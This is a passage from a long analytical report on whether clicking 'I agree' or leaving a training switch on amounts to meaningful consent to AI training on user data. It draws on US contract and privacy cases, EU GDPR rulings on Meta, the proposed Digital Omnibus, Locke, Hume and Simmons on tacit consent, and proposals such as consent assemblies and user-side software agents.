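The consumer side's objection seems more serious. *Heckman* shows that courts can police terms, but it took a large law firm, a federal appeal and an arbitration system so badly drafted that the side defending it couldn't explain it. Making agreement harder would not help consumers much either. If ClassPass relabelled its last button "I agree to the terms and redeem now", it would probably win the next case, and hardly any more of its customers would read the terms.

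The Restatement's approach is also hard to reconcile with the claim that clicking reveals a preference. Its drafters wanted to make agreement easy because they thought people wouldn't read the terms whatever the law required. A company can't sensibly rely on that argument to enforce its terms and then cite the same clicks as proof that its customers like them.

### What a ruling says about a user's wishes

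Suppose two fans bought tickets from Ticketmaster on the same day. One would welcome a quick private arbitration, and the other wants to join a class action. Whether a court enforces the arbitration clause or strikes it down, the ruling applies to both of them. A ruling that covers everyone who saw the same screen has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of what any of them wanted, because it is the same for people who like the term and people who hate it.

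A company that wins such a case has therefore shown only that it may hold its users to the term, not that the term reflects their choice. Likewise, a loss does not show that users objected to the term. The Ninth Circuit found New Era's rules unfair, but it did not find that ticket buyers opposed them, and most buyers had probably never heard of New Era.

The court's findings in reaching its ruling can still help interpret a click. If a judge finds that a company hid a term, or that customers had no alternative, their acceptance is weaker evidence of approval. If the judge finds that the notice was clear, it is a little more likely that some customers knew what they were accepting. But even a user who knew about a term and had alternatives might, like Ben, have accepted it only to get the rest of the bundle.

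### AI training clauses

No court seems to have decided whether a clause permitting AI training is unconscionable, though a ruling could have attracted little notice. Arbitrators may also have considered the question in private, and OpenAI's arbitration clause would keep many such disputes out of court.

The closest case concerns Photobucket, a photo-hosting service that still had its users' pictures in 2024, though most of them had stopped using it. As Goldman explains in *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, the company emailed its old users that year asking whether they wanted to keep or delete their accounts. Photobucket asked people who clicked a link in the email, even to delete an account, to accept new terms, which included consent to deriving biometric information from their photos for AI. It treated anyone who hadn't opted out within 45 days of July 22, 2024, as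 having agreed to its biometric policy.

Several people sued Photobucket over the alleged illegal use of more than 13 billion photos to train AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026). In March 2026, Judge Philip Brimmer ruled that Niki Hughes had to go to arbitration because the terms in force when she opened her account had notified her that Photobucket could impose new ones. The other three plaintiffs did not have to, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In complex decision, Judge Brimmer administratively closes lawsuit v. Photobucket* (2026). Brimmer put their claims on hold during her arbitration and temporarily closed the case, though any party can ask to reopen it for good cause.

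Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed* reports that the court, in ruling on Photobucket's motion to dismiss, said that passively keeping an account was not "continued use" that would bind a person to amended terms. This bears more directly on training than the arbitration rulings do. It would protect someone who had forgotten about her old holiday photos, but it would do less for someone who keeps chatting with Claude after Anthropic changes its terms, since she is plainly still using the service.

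Other courts have been wary of terms that change without warning. In *Trimble v. Entrata* (2026), which Goldman also covers, a federal appeals court considered the terms of a website where tenants paid rent. The terms bound tenants to whatever version was in force when they visited, so they could not see a change before accepting it. Two of the three judges held that, under Maryland law, the company had made no real promise, because it could rewrite its arbitration clause whenever it liked. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before materially harmful changes, which should make its terms easier to defend, but its other changes apply as soon as it posts them.

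A user who challenged OpenAI's current training clause as unconscionable would probably struggle. She could show that she had no chance to negotiate, which some California courts regard as procedural unconscionability in itself. She could add that the clause granting the permission mentions only improving services. But OpenAI explains in the next paragraph how to opt out, which makes it hard to argue that she had no choice. It would also be hard to persuade a judge that the clause is unusually harsh when all six developers that King and colleagues studied appear to do the same thing.

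A challenge would have a better chance against a company that applied a new training clause to users' old and intimate material without giving them a real way to refuse. Photobucket's users are close to being in that position. Even if a court struck down the clause, the company would lose only its contractual permission, and privacy law would determine whether it needed permission at all.

In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) see limited potential in stricter consent rules, and they discuss voiding problematic terms outright and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Penalties are worth considering because, in Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's loan experiment, most people said they would accept a fee that the contract disclosed, even after being deceived about it. If chatbot users react the same way, a company could lose nothing by including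 an unenforceable term, since most of the people it affects would never find out that no court would enforce it.

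## How data protection law tests consent to AI training

European data protection law comes closer than American contract law to testing what a person wants. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal ground for using anyone's personal data. One ground is consent, for which the GDPR sets strict conditions. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. Those people also have a right to object. In the main European dispute over AI training, Meta relied on legitimate interest, so the judges did not have to decide whether its users had consented.

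### The EU's definition of consent

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Many of the ways people accept a chatbot's terms would not meet these conditions.

| Condition | Roughly what it means | A click that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Freely given | The person has a real choice and can refuse without an unfair penalty | Ben can have the chatbot only if he accepts training |
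| Specific | The person agrees to this particular use | One "Accept" button covers training, arbitration and a cap on damages |
| Informed | The company has explained who will use the data and why | The company mentions improving its services but not training |
| Unambiguous | The person has said or done something that clearly shows agreement | A user leaves a preset switch alone |

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied the last of these conditions in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry form had two boxes. Entrants had to tick the first, which let other companies contact them with advertising. Planet49 had already ticked the second, which let it track their browsing with cookies, small files stored on their devices. Entrants could untick that box and still take part.

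The court held that leaving the tick in place was not consent. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2019), the judges thought it would be "impossible" to tell objectively whether someone who left it there had agreed, since she might have ignored the message. They also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to the cookies, because it showed only that she wanted to enter.

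Anthropic's 2025 screen had much the same design, with one large button to accept the whole update and a switch for AI training that was already on. If Anthropic had needed consent under the GDPR, the screen probably wouldn't have obtained valid consent, even from users who read the small print and were glad to help.

Valid consent under the GDPR doesn't prove that someone wants their data used. They may tick the box without thinking, or because they are tired of being asked. But doing nothing doesn't count as consent, so a company is more likely to leave out people who would have agreed than to include people who would have refused.

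### Consent on a dominant platform

A clear question doesn't help much if the person would lose too much by saying no. The Court of Justice considered this problem in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023). The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had objected to how Meta combined people's Facebook data with records of what they did on other websites and apps.

The judges held that people can validly consent to a dominant company's use of their data. But dominance can limit people's freedom to choose and create a clear imbalance between them and the company, so it is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the company has to prove that consent was freely given.

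The court also held that users must be able to refuse particular uses of their data that the service doesn't need, without giving up the service. The company may have to offer them an equivalent version without those uses, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Applied to chatbots, this rule would give Ben the option he lacked. He would pay up to $8 a month to avoid training, so he would buy a version without it that cost $5 more. Unlike his acceptance of the whole bundle, that choice would show how he feels about the training.

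Max Schrems, founder of the privacy group noyb, said the ruling meant that Meta could not use its dominance to "force people to agree to things they don't want", The Local reported. Schrems is right about force, but people can still freely agree to things they don't want. If the fee were $10, Ben would probably accept the training, and his consent could well be valid.

Meta had also argued that it didn't need consent for some of this processing. Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, explains that a company can rely on its contract with the user only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the main purpose of that contract. The judges also rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's personalised advertising. They thought users of a free social network would not reasonably expect it to use their data for this without consent, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.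 They also pointed to the scale of the data collection and the feeling of constant surveillance it might cause.

### Meta's AI training and the Cologne ruling

Meta first planned to train AI on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, but postponed this after feedback from regulators. On April 14, 2025, it announced it would go ahead, and by the end of the month it had notified users in its apps and by email. The training would cover adults' public posts and comments, going back to when they opened their accounts, and people's conversations with Meta's AI. Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and did not claim that everyone who failed to object had consented.

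Hamburg's data protection authority opened urgent proceedings to delay AI training on Germans' data by at least three months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on May 23, 2025, four days before the training was due to begin.

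Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) sets out the three-part test that a company must pass to rely on legitimate interest. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. The Cologne court accepted that developing an AI assistant to sell was a legitimate interest. It also accepted that Meta had considered alternatives, such as artificially generated data, and that they would not have worked as well.

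In the remaining step, the balancing, the judges gave weight to Meta having told people about the training and let them object. They thought an average user could object easily and that six weeks was long enough to decide. Users could also keep posts out of the training by making them private. But Meta was still notifying people in the second half of April, so some may have had closer to four weeks. Most of the users noyb surveyed also did not remember reading a notice.

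For a user, this works like any other opt-out, but the court could be more candid about why Meta may use the data. It did not need to treat a woman who missed the email as having agreed. It decided that Meta could use her posts without her consent, and gave reasons that she can dispute.

The judges also relied on the posts already being public. Betriebs-Berater (2025), a German business law journal, reports that search engines could find them. The court therefore thought it less serious if Meta's AI later repeated them. Meta had also removed direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers.

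This argument doesn't help much with chatbot conversations, because a person who types her sister's symptoms into ChatGPT hasn't made them public. It also doesn't fully settle the case of someone who made a post public for other people to read, years before anyone thought of using it to train a chatbot.

The last factor was what users could expect. The court held that people could expect Meta to train AI on anything they had posted since June 26, 2024, when Facebook told them about its plans. Taylor Wessing's note on the judgment explains that a line in a privacy policy might not have been enough, because people usually don't notice such lines. The court still let Meta use older posts, so it must have thought that the other safeguards made up for users not expecting this.

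Meta created this expectation itself by announcing the training, and users can expect training without wanting it. The Court of Justice seems to have meant something stricter by expectation in 2023, since Facebook had been selling personalised advertising for years and the judges still thought users would not expect it without their consent.

The court suggested that companies might not have to explain as much if they use the data to improve a product people already use, because users are more likely to expect this. That would help OpenAI and Anthropic, which train chatbots on chats. Their case would be weaker than Meta's on whether the data are public, but perhaps stronger on what users expect.

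### Other people's data and later decisions

The consumer centre also argued that Meta needed explicit consent for sensitive information, such as details of people's health or religion. The court disagreed where users had made the information public themselves. Where someone else had posted it, the judges compared Meta to a search engine, which has to act when the person affected asks for removal.

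So if a woman writes publicly about her sister's illness, the sister has to find out and complain. Requiring the woman's consent wouldn't solve this, because she can't consent on her sister's behalf. In a later case, a Dutch foundation argued that people without accounts had no way to object, and that users could object only to Meta's use of what they had posted themselves.

The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) refused an injunction in that case on August 12. The foundation had known about the training since April but did not apply until June 27, a month after the training began. The judges held that the matter was therefore not urgent, so they did not decide whether the training was lawful.

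The judges did comment on Meta's safeguards. Meta had conceded that its model might reveal personal data about private individuals, though it thought this extremely unlikely. The judges concluded from this that the model certainly contained such data. Their comment doesn't contradict the Cologne ruling, which never required Meta to remove all personal data, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the removal of names and telephone numbers.

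The Cologne ruling is also a limited precedent. The court made only a preliminary review in an expedited case (Digital Policy Alert, *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*, 2025). The parties could not appeal, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025). The Court of Justice might weigh the same facts differently.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, had already accepted in a December 2024 opinion that legitimate interest can justify training AI models if companies take appropriate safeguards and respect people's rights. The Board did not approve Meta's training or anyone else's, and regulators still have to judge each case on its facts.

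### The EU's proposed changes

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest for AI. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, included this change in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital rules it published in November 2025. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, opposed the idea in a draft of April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. They had changed their position by October.

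On October 21, 2026, the Council agreed on a text that includes the rule as Article 88bis. Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that companies could use personal data to develop and run AI systems without consent. They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, take protective measures and respect the right to object. The training material could contain sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the AI's answers.

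noyb objects that companies would almost always win this balancing. In noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026), it argues that the rule would presume that AI companies' interests come first, even for data people entered decades ago and for people who have never used the companies' products. It adds that the safeguards are mostly ones that the GDPR already requires. Schrems told The Irish Times that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

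noyb is right that the rule would cover old data and that much of the protection isn't new. Its claim that using data for AI would "automatically" be lawful goes too far if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test remains. But a judge might reasonably take an express mention of AI in the GDPR as a sign that legislators want the companies to win most of these cases.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), although noyb wrote that Germany had supported it. Germany seems to have objected mainly over trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote is weak evidence that it wanted people to have more say over AI training.

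As of December 2026, none of this is law. The European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. The Parliament's members are far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments they have proposed to the privacy rules alone.

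Under the Council's text, a website would still need consent to track visitors across other sites, and would have to let them refuse with one click. But a company could train AI on the same people's posts without asking them.

### American law and the reasonable user

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. In American lawsuits over data collection, companies often raise consent as a defence. In *Calhoun v. Google*, the Ninth Circuit (2024) explained how to judge whether a company's disclosures support that defence.

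The plaintiffs used Google's Chrome browser and had chosen not to sync it with their Google accounts. Google had written in its Chrome notice that it would not receive certain information "unless you choose to turn on sync", but the plaintiffs alleged that it collected their data anyway. Google pointed to its general privacy policy, where it had written that it collects information about people's activity on other sites that use its services.

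The trial judge found that the users had consented, reasoning that Google collected this data whatever browser people used. The appeals court reversed, holding that the judge should have asked whether a reasonable user reading the disclosures would think she was consenting to the collection. The standard is what such a user would understand, "not what a technical expert would", according to a passage quoted in JD Supra's *Calhoun v. Google*. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the users had consented.

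The CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, had urged the judges to let companies rely on general, clear policies because online services keep changing. Listing every use in advance is difficult, but Google's problem was that it made a specific promise in one document and relied on broader wording in another. EPIC argued to the court that people who declined to sync had not consented to the more invasive practices in the general policy (*Ninth Circuit Revives Case Challenging Google’s Bait-and-Switch Data Practices*, 2024).

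Under *Calhoun*, courts must pay more attention to what a company has told people than they do in cases about whether a notice was easy to see. This could matter to a ChatGPT user who has turned training off but later rates an answer, since OpenAI may still train on that conversation. A court would have to decide whether someone who had read both the label on the training switch and OpenAI's help page would understand that rating an answer has this effect.

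The reasonable user in *Calhoun* is an imaginary person who reads both disclosures, which hardly any real users would have done. A court could therefore find that a woman consented to training even though she never opened them, or that the disclosures were too confusing for consent even though she would have been happy to agree.

### Quiet changes and lawsuits over training

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its February 2024 post *AI (and other) Companies* warns that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

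The FTC cited a case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the FTC had accused the company of changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data with other companies, without notifying customers or getting their consent. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review thought the FTC's warning applied to the many businesses that already hold customer data and now want to train AI on it.

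Anthropic's 2025 update would probably pass the FTC's test, despite its preset switch, because Anthropic showed users the change on screen and applied it to old chats only if users resumed them. The FTC asked whether a company had hidden a change and applied it to data it already held, not whether users liked the change. The FTC's warning created no new rule, and the agency's leadership has changed since.

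Few American lawsuits over training on users' own content seem to have reached the question of consent. In the Photobucket case, the court held that people who passively kept old accounts had not accepted new terms through "continued use". The court decided how a person can accept terms, but not what she would have to know about the training.

A proposed class action in Illinois accuses Meta of using facial data from people's Facebook and Instagram photos to train AI. Illinois has an unusually strict biometric privacy law, which generally requires companies to get a person's written permission before scanning their face. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta asked the judge to dismiss the case in November 2026, arguing that the plaintiffs could not show it had used their particular photos and that the law did not apply to it because it has a financial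 services subsidiary. Neither argument depends on users having agreed. Meta may still raise consent as a defence later, as companies often do once the facts are clearer.

### Why a company might not want to ask

Where the law sets a high standard for consent, companies often rely on another legal basis. Cornelißen writes that AI providers in Europe frequently use legitimate interest as the basis for training. In the Schleswig case, Meta argued that getting users' consent would be disproportionate.

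Companies may avoid asking for consent because they expect few people to say yes. With consent, a company would not have to argue over whose interests weigh more, so one confident of its users' agreement would have a good reason to ask. Meta's decision not to ask is therefore some evidence that it expected few users to opt in.

A low opt-in rate could mean that most people refused or that most didn't answer. Suppose a company emails a million users to ask whether it may train on their posts. If 10 per cent answer and 90 per cent of those say yes, it gets permission from 90,000 people. If everyone answers and 9 per cent say yes, it gets the same number. The company would have the same reason to avoid asking in both cases, although most people who answered agreed in the first and refused in the second.

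A company might also avoid consent even if it expected most people to agree. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent at any time, which is a problem once a model has learned from their data. Users can't consent for the other people they write about. A dominant company such as Meta would have to prove that its users had chosen freely, and a court might decide that they hadn't. The people who agreed might also not be typical of a company's users.

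Meta could find out what its users want by asking a random sample of them and following up with those who didn't reply. It has a reason not to, because if most of them opposed the use of their data in AI training, Meta's opponents would cite the result the next time a court weighed the company's interests against its users' interests.

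## Whether consent of this kind can make AI training legitimate

In Cologne, Meta defended its AI training on the merits and did not claim that its users had consented. A company that relies on its terms of service can try a simpler defence:

1. The people whose data the company trains on agreed to it.
2. People who agree to something give up their complaint against it.
3. If those people have no complaint, the company has the moral standing to go ahead.
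4. The training is therefore legitimate.

Part of the appeal of relying on consent is that nobody has to decide whether the training is good. Users don't have to want it either, since a person can authorise something she would rather didn't happen. Political philosophers have argued over a very similar defence of government since the 17th century, because states also claim authority over people who have never signed anything.

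### From using a road to using a website

In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke (1689) argued that only a person's own consent can put him under a government. Few people ever swear allegiance to one, so Locke also allowed for tacit consent, which people give without saying anything. He thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or is "barely travelling freely on the highway" has tacitly agreed to obey its laws. Browsewrap terms follow the same reasoning, in that using a website counts as agreeing to its terms.

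Locke also set limits on tacit consent that would be awkward for a chatbot company. It lasts only as long as a person enjoys what the country provides, so someone who sells his land and leaves owes its government nothing more. A user who leaves Claude can't take her chats out of the models Anthropic has already trained. The company could answer that a traveller doesn't get his tolls back either, which is a fair comparison if the user knew she was giving her chats in exchange for the service. Locke held too that a father can't bind his children by any agreement, which suggests that a user can't agree to terms on her sister's behalf.

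David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country proves very little about consent. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no free choice about leaving. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would have to jump into the ocean to escape the captain's authority.

Someone who posted on a forum in 2012 is in a similar position, with much less at stake. She was there before the training began, and leaving now won't undo it. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing about its ruler and laws. A person who opens a ChatGPT account in 2026 is more like that foreigner, but only if she already knows about the training.

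Hume added that people can tacitly consent only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. Users who know about the training but believe nothing they do will stop it, like some of the resigned users in Kwesi and colleagues' study, haven't consented by this test, even if they keep chatting.

### When silence counts as agreement

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, accepted that silence can be real consent. In his example, a chairman tells a company's board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed to come on Tuesday. That includes a member who hates the new time but is too embarrassed to be the only objector, according to *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a set of notes on one of his earlier papers.

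Simmons sets five conditions for treating silence this way. The table applies them to a user who leaves a training switch on.

| Simmons's condition | OpenAI's standing switch | Anthropic's 2025 screen |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that her consent is in question | Only if she has heard of the switch | She knows she is accepting new terms, but may miss the switch |
| She has a definite period in which to object, and knows how | She can object at any time, but there is no set period | Until October 8, 2025 |
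| She knows when it becomes too late | No | She knows the deadline, but not when a training run begins |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes, once she finds the setting | Yes |
| Objecting doesn't cost her dearly | She keeps the chatbot | She keeps the chatbot |

The last two conditions are the easiest for a company to meet. Simmons imagines a board whose members can object only by turning a perfect back handspring or cutting off an arm. Such demands would invalidate their consent, but feeling nervous about the chairman or fearing that he won't offer a lift to the station would not. By that standard, losing a chatbot that suggests recipes would not be too severe a consequence of refusing. Losing the only platform where one's community meets might be, so Sabrina's silence is harder to count as consent than that of a user who can switch training off.

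Silence counts as agreement only after a deadline for objecting has passed. A switch that users can turn off at any time sets no such deadline, though it may seem more generous. If the chairman had told the board to object whenever they liked, nobody could have said on Thursday that they had agreed. A chatbot company could set a deadline by writing to users that it will start training on May's chats on June 30, and that they can withdraw those chats until then.

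Awareness is much harder to secure. Simmons insists that even tacit consent must be deliberate, and he calls Locke's suggestion that people can give it unintentionally "a patent absurdity". To meet this condition, a company would have to stop each user and tell her that it will treat her silence as agreement. Once it had her attention, it could just as easily ask her to choose yes or no instead of interpreting her silence.

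Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke in a way more favorable to companies. He treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, and says contrary evidence can overturn that presumption. A company might then presume that users agree to training until they tell it otherwise.

Presuming that silent users agree is reasonable only if most of them do, which is doubtful when many have never considered the training. Objecting must also make a difference, and an objection does not affect models that a company has already trained.

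### How much an agreement can give up

Suppose a user meets every condition. She read the small print on Anthropic's screen, understood it, and left the training switch on because she was happy to help. She has given up any complaint about the training, so it would be odd for her to say later that Anthropic had wronged her by doing it.

A user who thinks AI companies are reckless can still freely let one of them train on her recipes. Some people would say her permission isn't valid if the company is a bad one. The philosopher John Rawls argued along these lines about governments, comparing unjust institutions to extortion. Simmons replies that a promise to a villain is still a promise, as long as the villain didn't force it.

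Whether a user's consent can justify a use of her data depends more on what she agrees to than on whom she agrees with. In another of Simmons's examples, a man promises a friend half his income and also promises to help him commit a murder. Both are real promises, but only the one about money binds him. Similarly, a user's permission can't make it acceptable for a company to use her chats to expose her sister's illness, because she can give up only her own right to complain, not her sister's.

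Within limits, people who agree to the terms therefore do give up a complaint. But their agreement isn't enough to make the training legitimate, because the training also affects people who didn't agree.

### What one person's data reveals about another

Chats can reveal things about people they never mention. A company that knows a great deal about one woman's health can make a good guess about her sister's. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a market in which this happens. In the model, a user has less reason to protect her own data once other people's data have revealed information about her, so the price of data falls and people share too much.

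Suppose Rosa values keeping her health risks private from a company at $10 a month, and her sister Julia's data would reveal 70 per cent of that information. As long as Julia keeps her data private, Rosa would want at least $10 a month for her own. Once Julia shares hers, Rosa has lost $7 worth of privacy whatever she does, so she would accept anything over $3 for her data.

The company offers each of them $4. Julia hardly minds sharing her data, so she accepts. Rosa accepts too, because accepting leaves her $1 better off than refusing would. But she is $6 worse off than if neither of them had shared.

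Even if Rosa consented freely after reading and understanding every word, she would still prefer that the company had made neither offer, and nobody gave her that choice. An analyst who saw her accept $4 would conclude that she values her privacy at no more than $4, when she values it at $10. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about prices. People may knowingly sell their data at a low price because most of what it would reveal is already known.

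In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the kind of competition Easterbrook relied on doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. They find that, under some conditions, shutting down the data market would leave people better off, though they also propose a less drastic scheme in which an intermediary handles the sharing.

How much one person's data reveals depends on how similar people are. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) describes two extremes. At one, everybody has the same underlying taste, and each person's data show it with some random error. If the error has a variance of σ², a company that averages the data of N people can estimate the taste with a variance of

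σ² / N

If one person refuses, the variance becomes σ² / (N − 1). With a million users, her refusal raises it by about one part in a million, so the company knows her taste almost as well as before. At the other extreme, people's characteristics are unrelated, and the company can learn nothing about her from other people's data alone. Inherited diseases are closer to the first case, and passwords to the second.

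These models describe companies that want to predict things about particular people, whereas a developer training a chatbot mostly wants it to write good answers, so much of the training may have little effect on others. But a chatbot trained on thousands of chats in which people with a certain illness describe their tiredness could recognise the illness in someone who had turned training off.

Viljoen (2021) concludes in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that rules about data are a collective matter, and that societies should move from individual rights towards more democratic institutions. LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, a summary of the argument, calls the ties that data create between people "horizontal data relations". Companies collect data largely to relate people to one another, so many of the interests at stake belong to whole populations, and individuals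 can't protect their share of them by negotiating better contracts.

This is a strong objection to relying on users' agreement, but it doesn't show that the training is wrong. A new bakery can put the one next door out of business, and nobody thinks it needs the older bakery's consent. An AI company may likewise be entitled to affect people who never agreed to anything, but it must be able to justify doing so to them as well as to its users.

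### Reasons that don't depend on a click

Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government, but he thought it had hardly ever existed and concluded that governments must have some other foundation too. A company whose users clicked "agree" without reading could similarly try to justify training on their data by appealing to the fairness of its terms, the benefits of its products or the law.

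Whether anyone accepted the terms matters less if everyone affected could reasonably accept them. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought Locke's theory came down to something like this. She argued that if merely being in a country counts as consent, then consent can't distinguish good governments from bad ones, and people must owe obedience because the government deserves it. Simmons thinks she misread Locke, who could have held that consent is necessary but not always enough. Her reasoning still fits terms of service fairly well. If nearly anything a user does counts as acceptance, a company that wants to justify its terms should defend their content.

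It is hard to say what people could reasonably accept, and the company that wrote the terms is not the best judge. Surveys can help a little. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Of the public, 90 per cent were against and 4 per cent in favour, compared with 64 per cent against and 31 per cent in favour among the practitioners.

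These figures don't represent any country's population. Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site. Most respondents lived in Europe, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30 per cent of the public group worked in technology outside AI. Before the researchers removed people with too little AI knowledge, about two-thirds of the practitioners were academics, who may feel differently from people at the companies.

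The wording also matters. Loakman and Lin discuss the results as if the question were about copyrighted material, but respondents were asked about public data more broadly. The question didn't cover private chats or a service with an opt-out. Someone who answered "no" was rejecting training without consent, and might have said yes if a company had asked her. In the Swiss study, nearly everyone agreed when a research project asked. So the survey is better evidence that people think companies should ask than that they dislike AI training.

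Better chatbots may not be enough to justify training on people's data, though a company could argue that everyone benefits, including people who never use the training switch. In the public group, 83 per cent thought AI's present impact on society was negative, although more than half of them used chatbots in their free time. They could be wrong about that, but a benefit doesn't always give someone permission to provide it. A surgeon, for example, needs a patient's permission even to remove a mole the patient doesn't want. Some of the people in the training data will also never use a chatbot, and may lose work to one.

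Laws made by elected bodies avoid some of these problems. A parliament can consider the interests of people who have no account with the company, and voters can replace its members. EU governments have backed a rule that would let companies train AI on personal data as a legitimate interest. If it becomes law, a company that follows it will have a better claim to legitimacy than one that can cite only its own terms.

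That claim would still have weaknesses. Few people choose a government for its policy on AI training, while AI companies care a great deal about it and can afford to lobby. A chatbot may also be trained on data from people in countries whose parliaments have made no decision about AI training. In *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, Pasquale and Carter (2025) think strong government regulation may well be the best answer, but that American politics makes it "exceedingly unlikely" at the federal level.

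### Letting a small group consent for everyone

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose leaving the decision to a randomly chosen group of people, which they call a consent assembly. They model it on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. The organisers then draw about 30 to 200 people from those who volunteer, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and other characteristics. The members hear from experts and interested parties, then discuss the question among themselves.

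A consent assembly could accept a use of data, accept it with conditions, or reject it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 per cent of members support.

In one example, a start-up offers to pay several platforms to train AI on pictures that people uploaded years ago. The platforms can't trace everyone involved, since some users have deleted their accounts and many pictures show people who never had one. A data protection authority therefore convenes an assembly of users and non-users. The assembly refuses the offer because nobody who uploaded a picture at the time could have known that such technology would exist.

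Kyi and colleagues invented this assembly, the start-up and the verdict to show how the procedure might work, and asked an outside expert whether it was realistic. The refusal is therefore not evidence of what real people would decide. In their other invented example, about using data to improve websites, the assembly agrees on conditions.

Real assemblies have dealt with harder questions, including abortion and same-sex marriage in Ireland and climate policy in France. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with groups of this kind on what the public wants from AI. But Kyi and colleagues don't describe any real assembly that decided whether a company could train on people's data.

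The proposal addresses two of the main defects of clicking "I agree". Members would know what they were deciding, and the group could include people like the sister, whose information is in other people's chats. But the result may not be consent. Hume observed that when England changed its king in 1688, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. He didn't doubt that most of the ten million were content with the outcome, but they had not been given a choice. Similarly, an assembly of a hundred people would be deciding for users who had no choice, including any who would have voted against its decision.

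Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that individuals would lose some autonomy, and suggest letting them opt out of the assembly's decision. Opting out might work for chatbot accounts. In their own example, though, it would fail many of the people it is meant to protect, because a platform that can't trace someone to ask for her consent also can't remove her pictures when she objects.

They also consider giving assemblies the more modest role of recommending defaults that each person can accept or change. This seems better. A user who keeps a default because she trusts the people who chose it has more reason to trust them if they were a cross-section of the public with nothing to gain. But if the members split 60 to 40 against training, they would fall short of the 75 per cent needed to recommend anything, and most chatbot companies would presumably go on training by default.

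### Software that says no

Pasquale and Carter instead suggest giving each person a software agent that reads terms and turns down the ones she would object to. They were responding to Robin Kar and Xiaowei Yu, who proposed that courts enforce online terms only if the company has communicated them cooperatively enough for both sides to share an understanding of them. If courts did this, companies would start making short, clear requests for permission, but Pasquale and Carter doubt that people would read those either.

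The agent might begin with a short interview about what its user objects to, much as some patients record their wishes for end-of-life care on a form. It would then judge each new request by her answers. CLAUDETTE, an earlier research system trained on 50 consumer contracts, could find about 80 per cent of potentially unfair clauses. Spotting a clause that allows AI training should be feasible too, though companies don't always use the obvious words.

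Refusing helps only if the user can keep the service. Pasquale and Carter therefore suggest a law that would stop companies from cutting off existing customers who decline new terms. Without such a law, an agent that refused the whole contract would leave Ben without a chatbot.

They also see two ways in which companies could turn the agents to their own advantage:

- Companies could band together to promote lenient agents of their own, which might play down the risks of bad terms or even collect data themselves. App stores run by large technology firms could rank them above stricter ones. Governments could respond by licensing agents, by making their developers legally bound to serve the user's interests, or by providing public ones.
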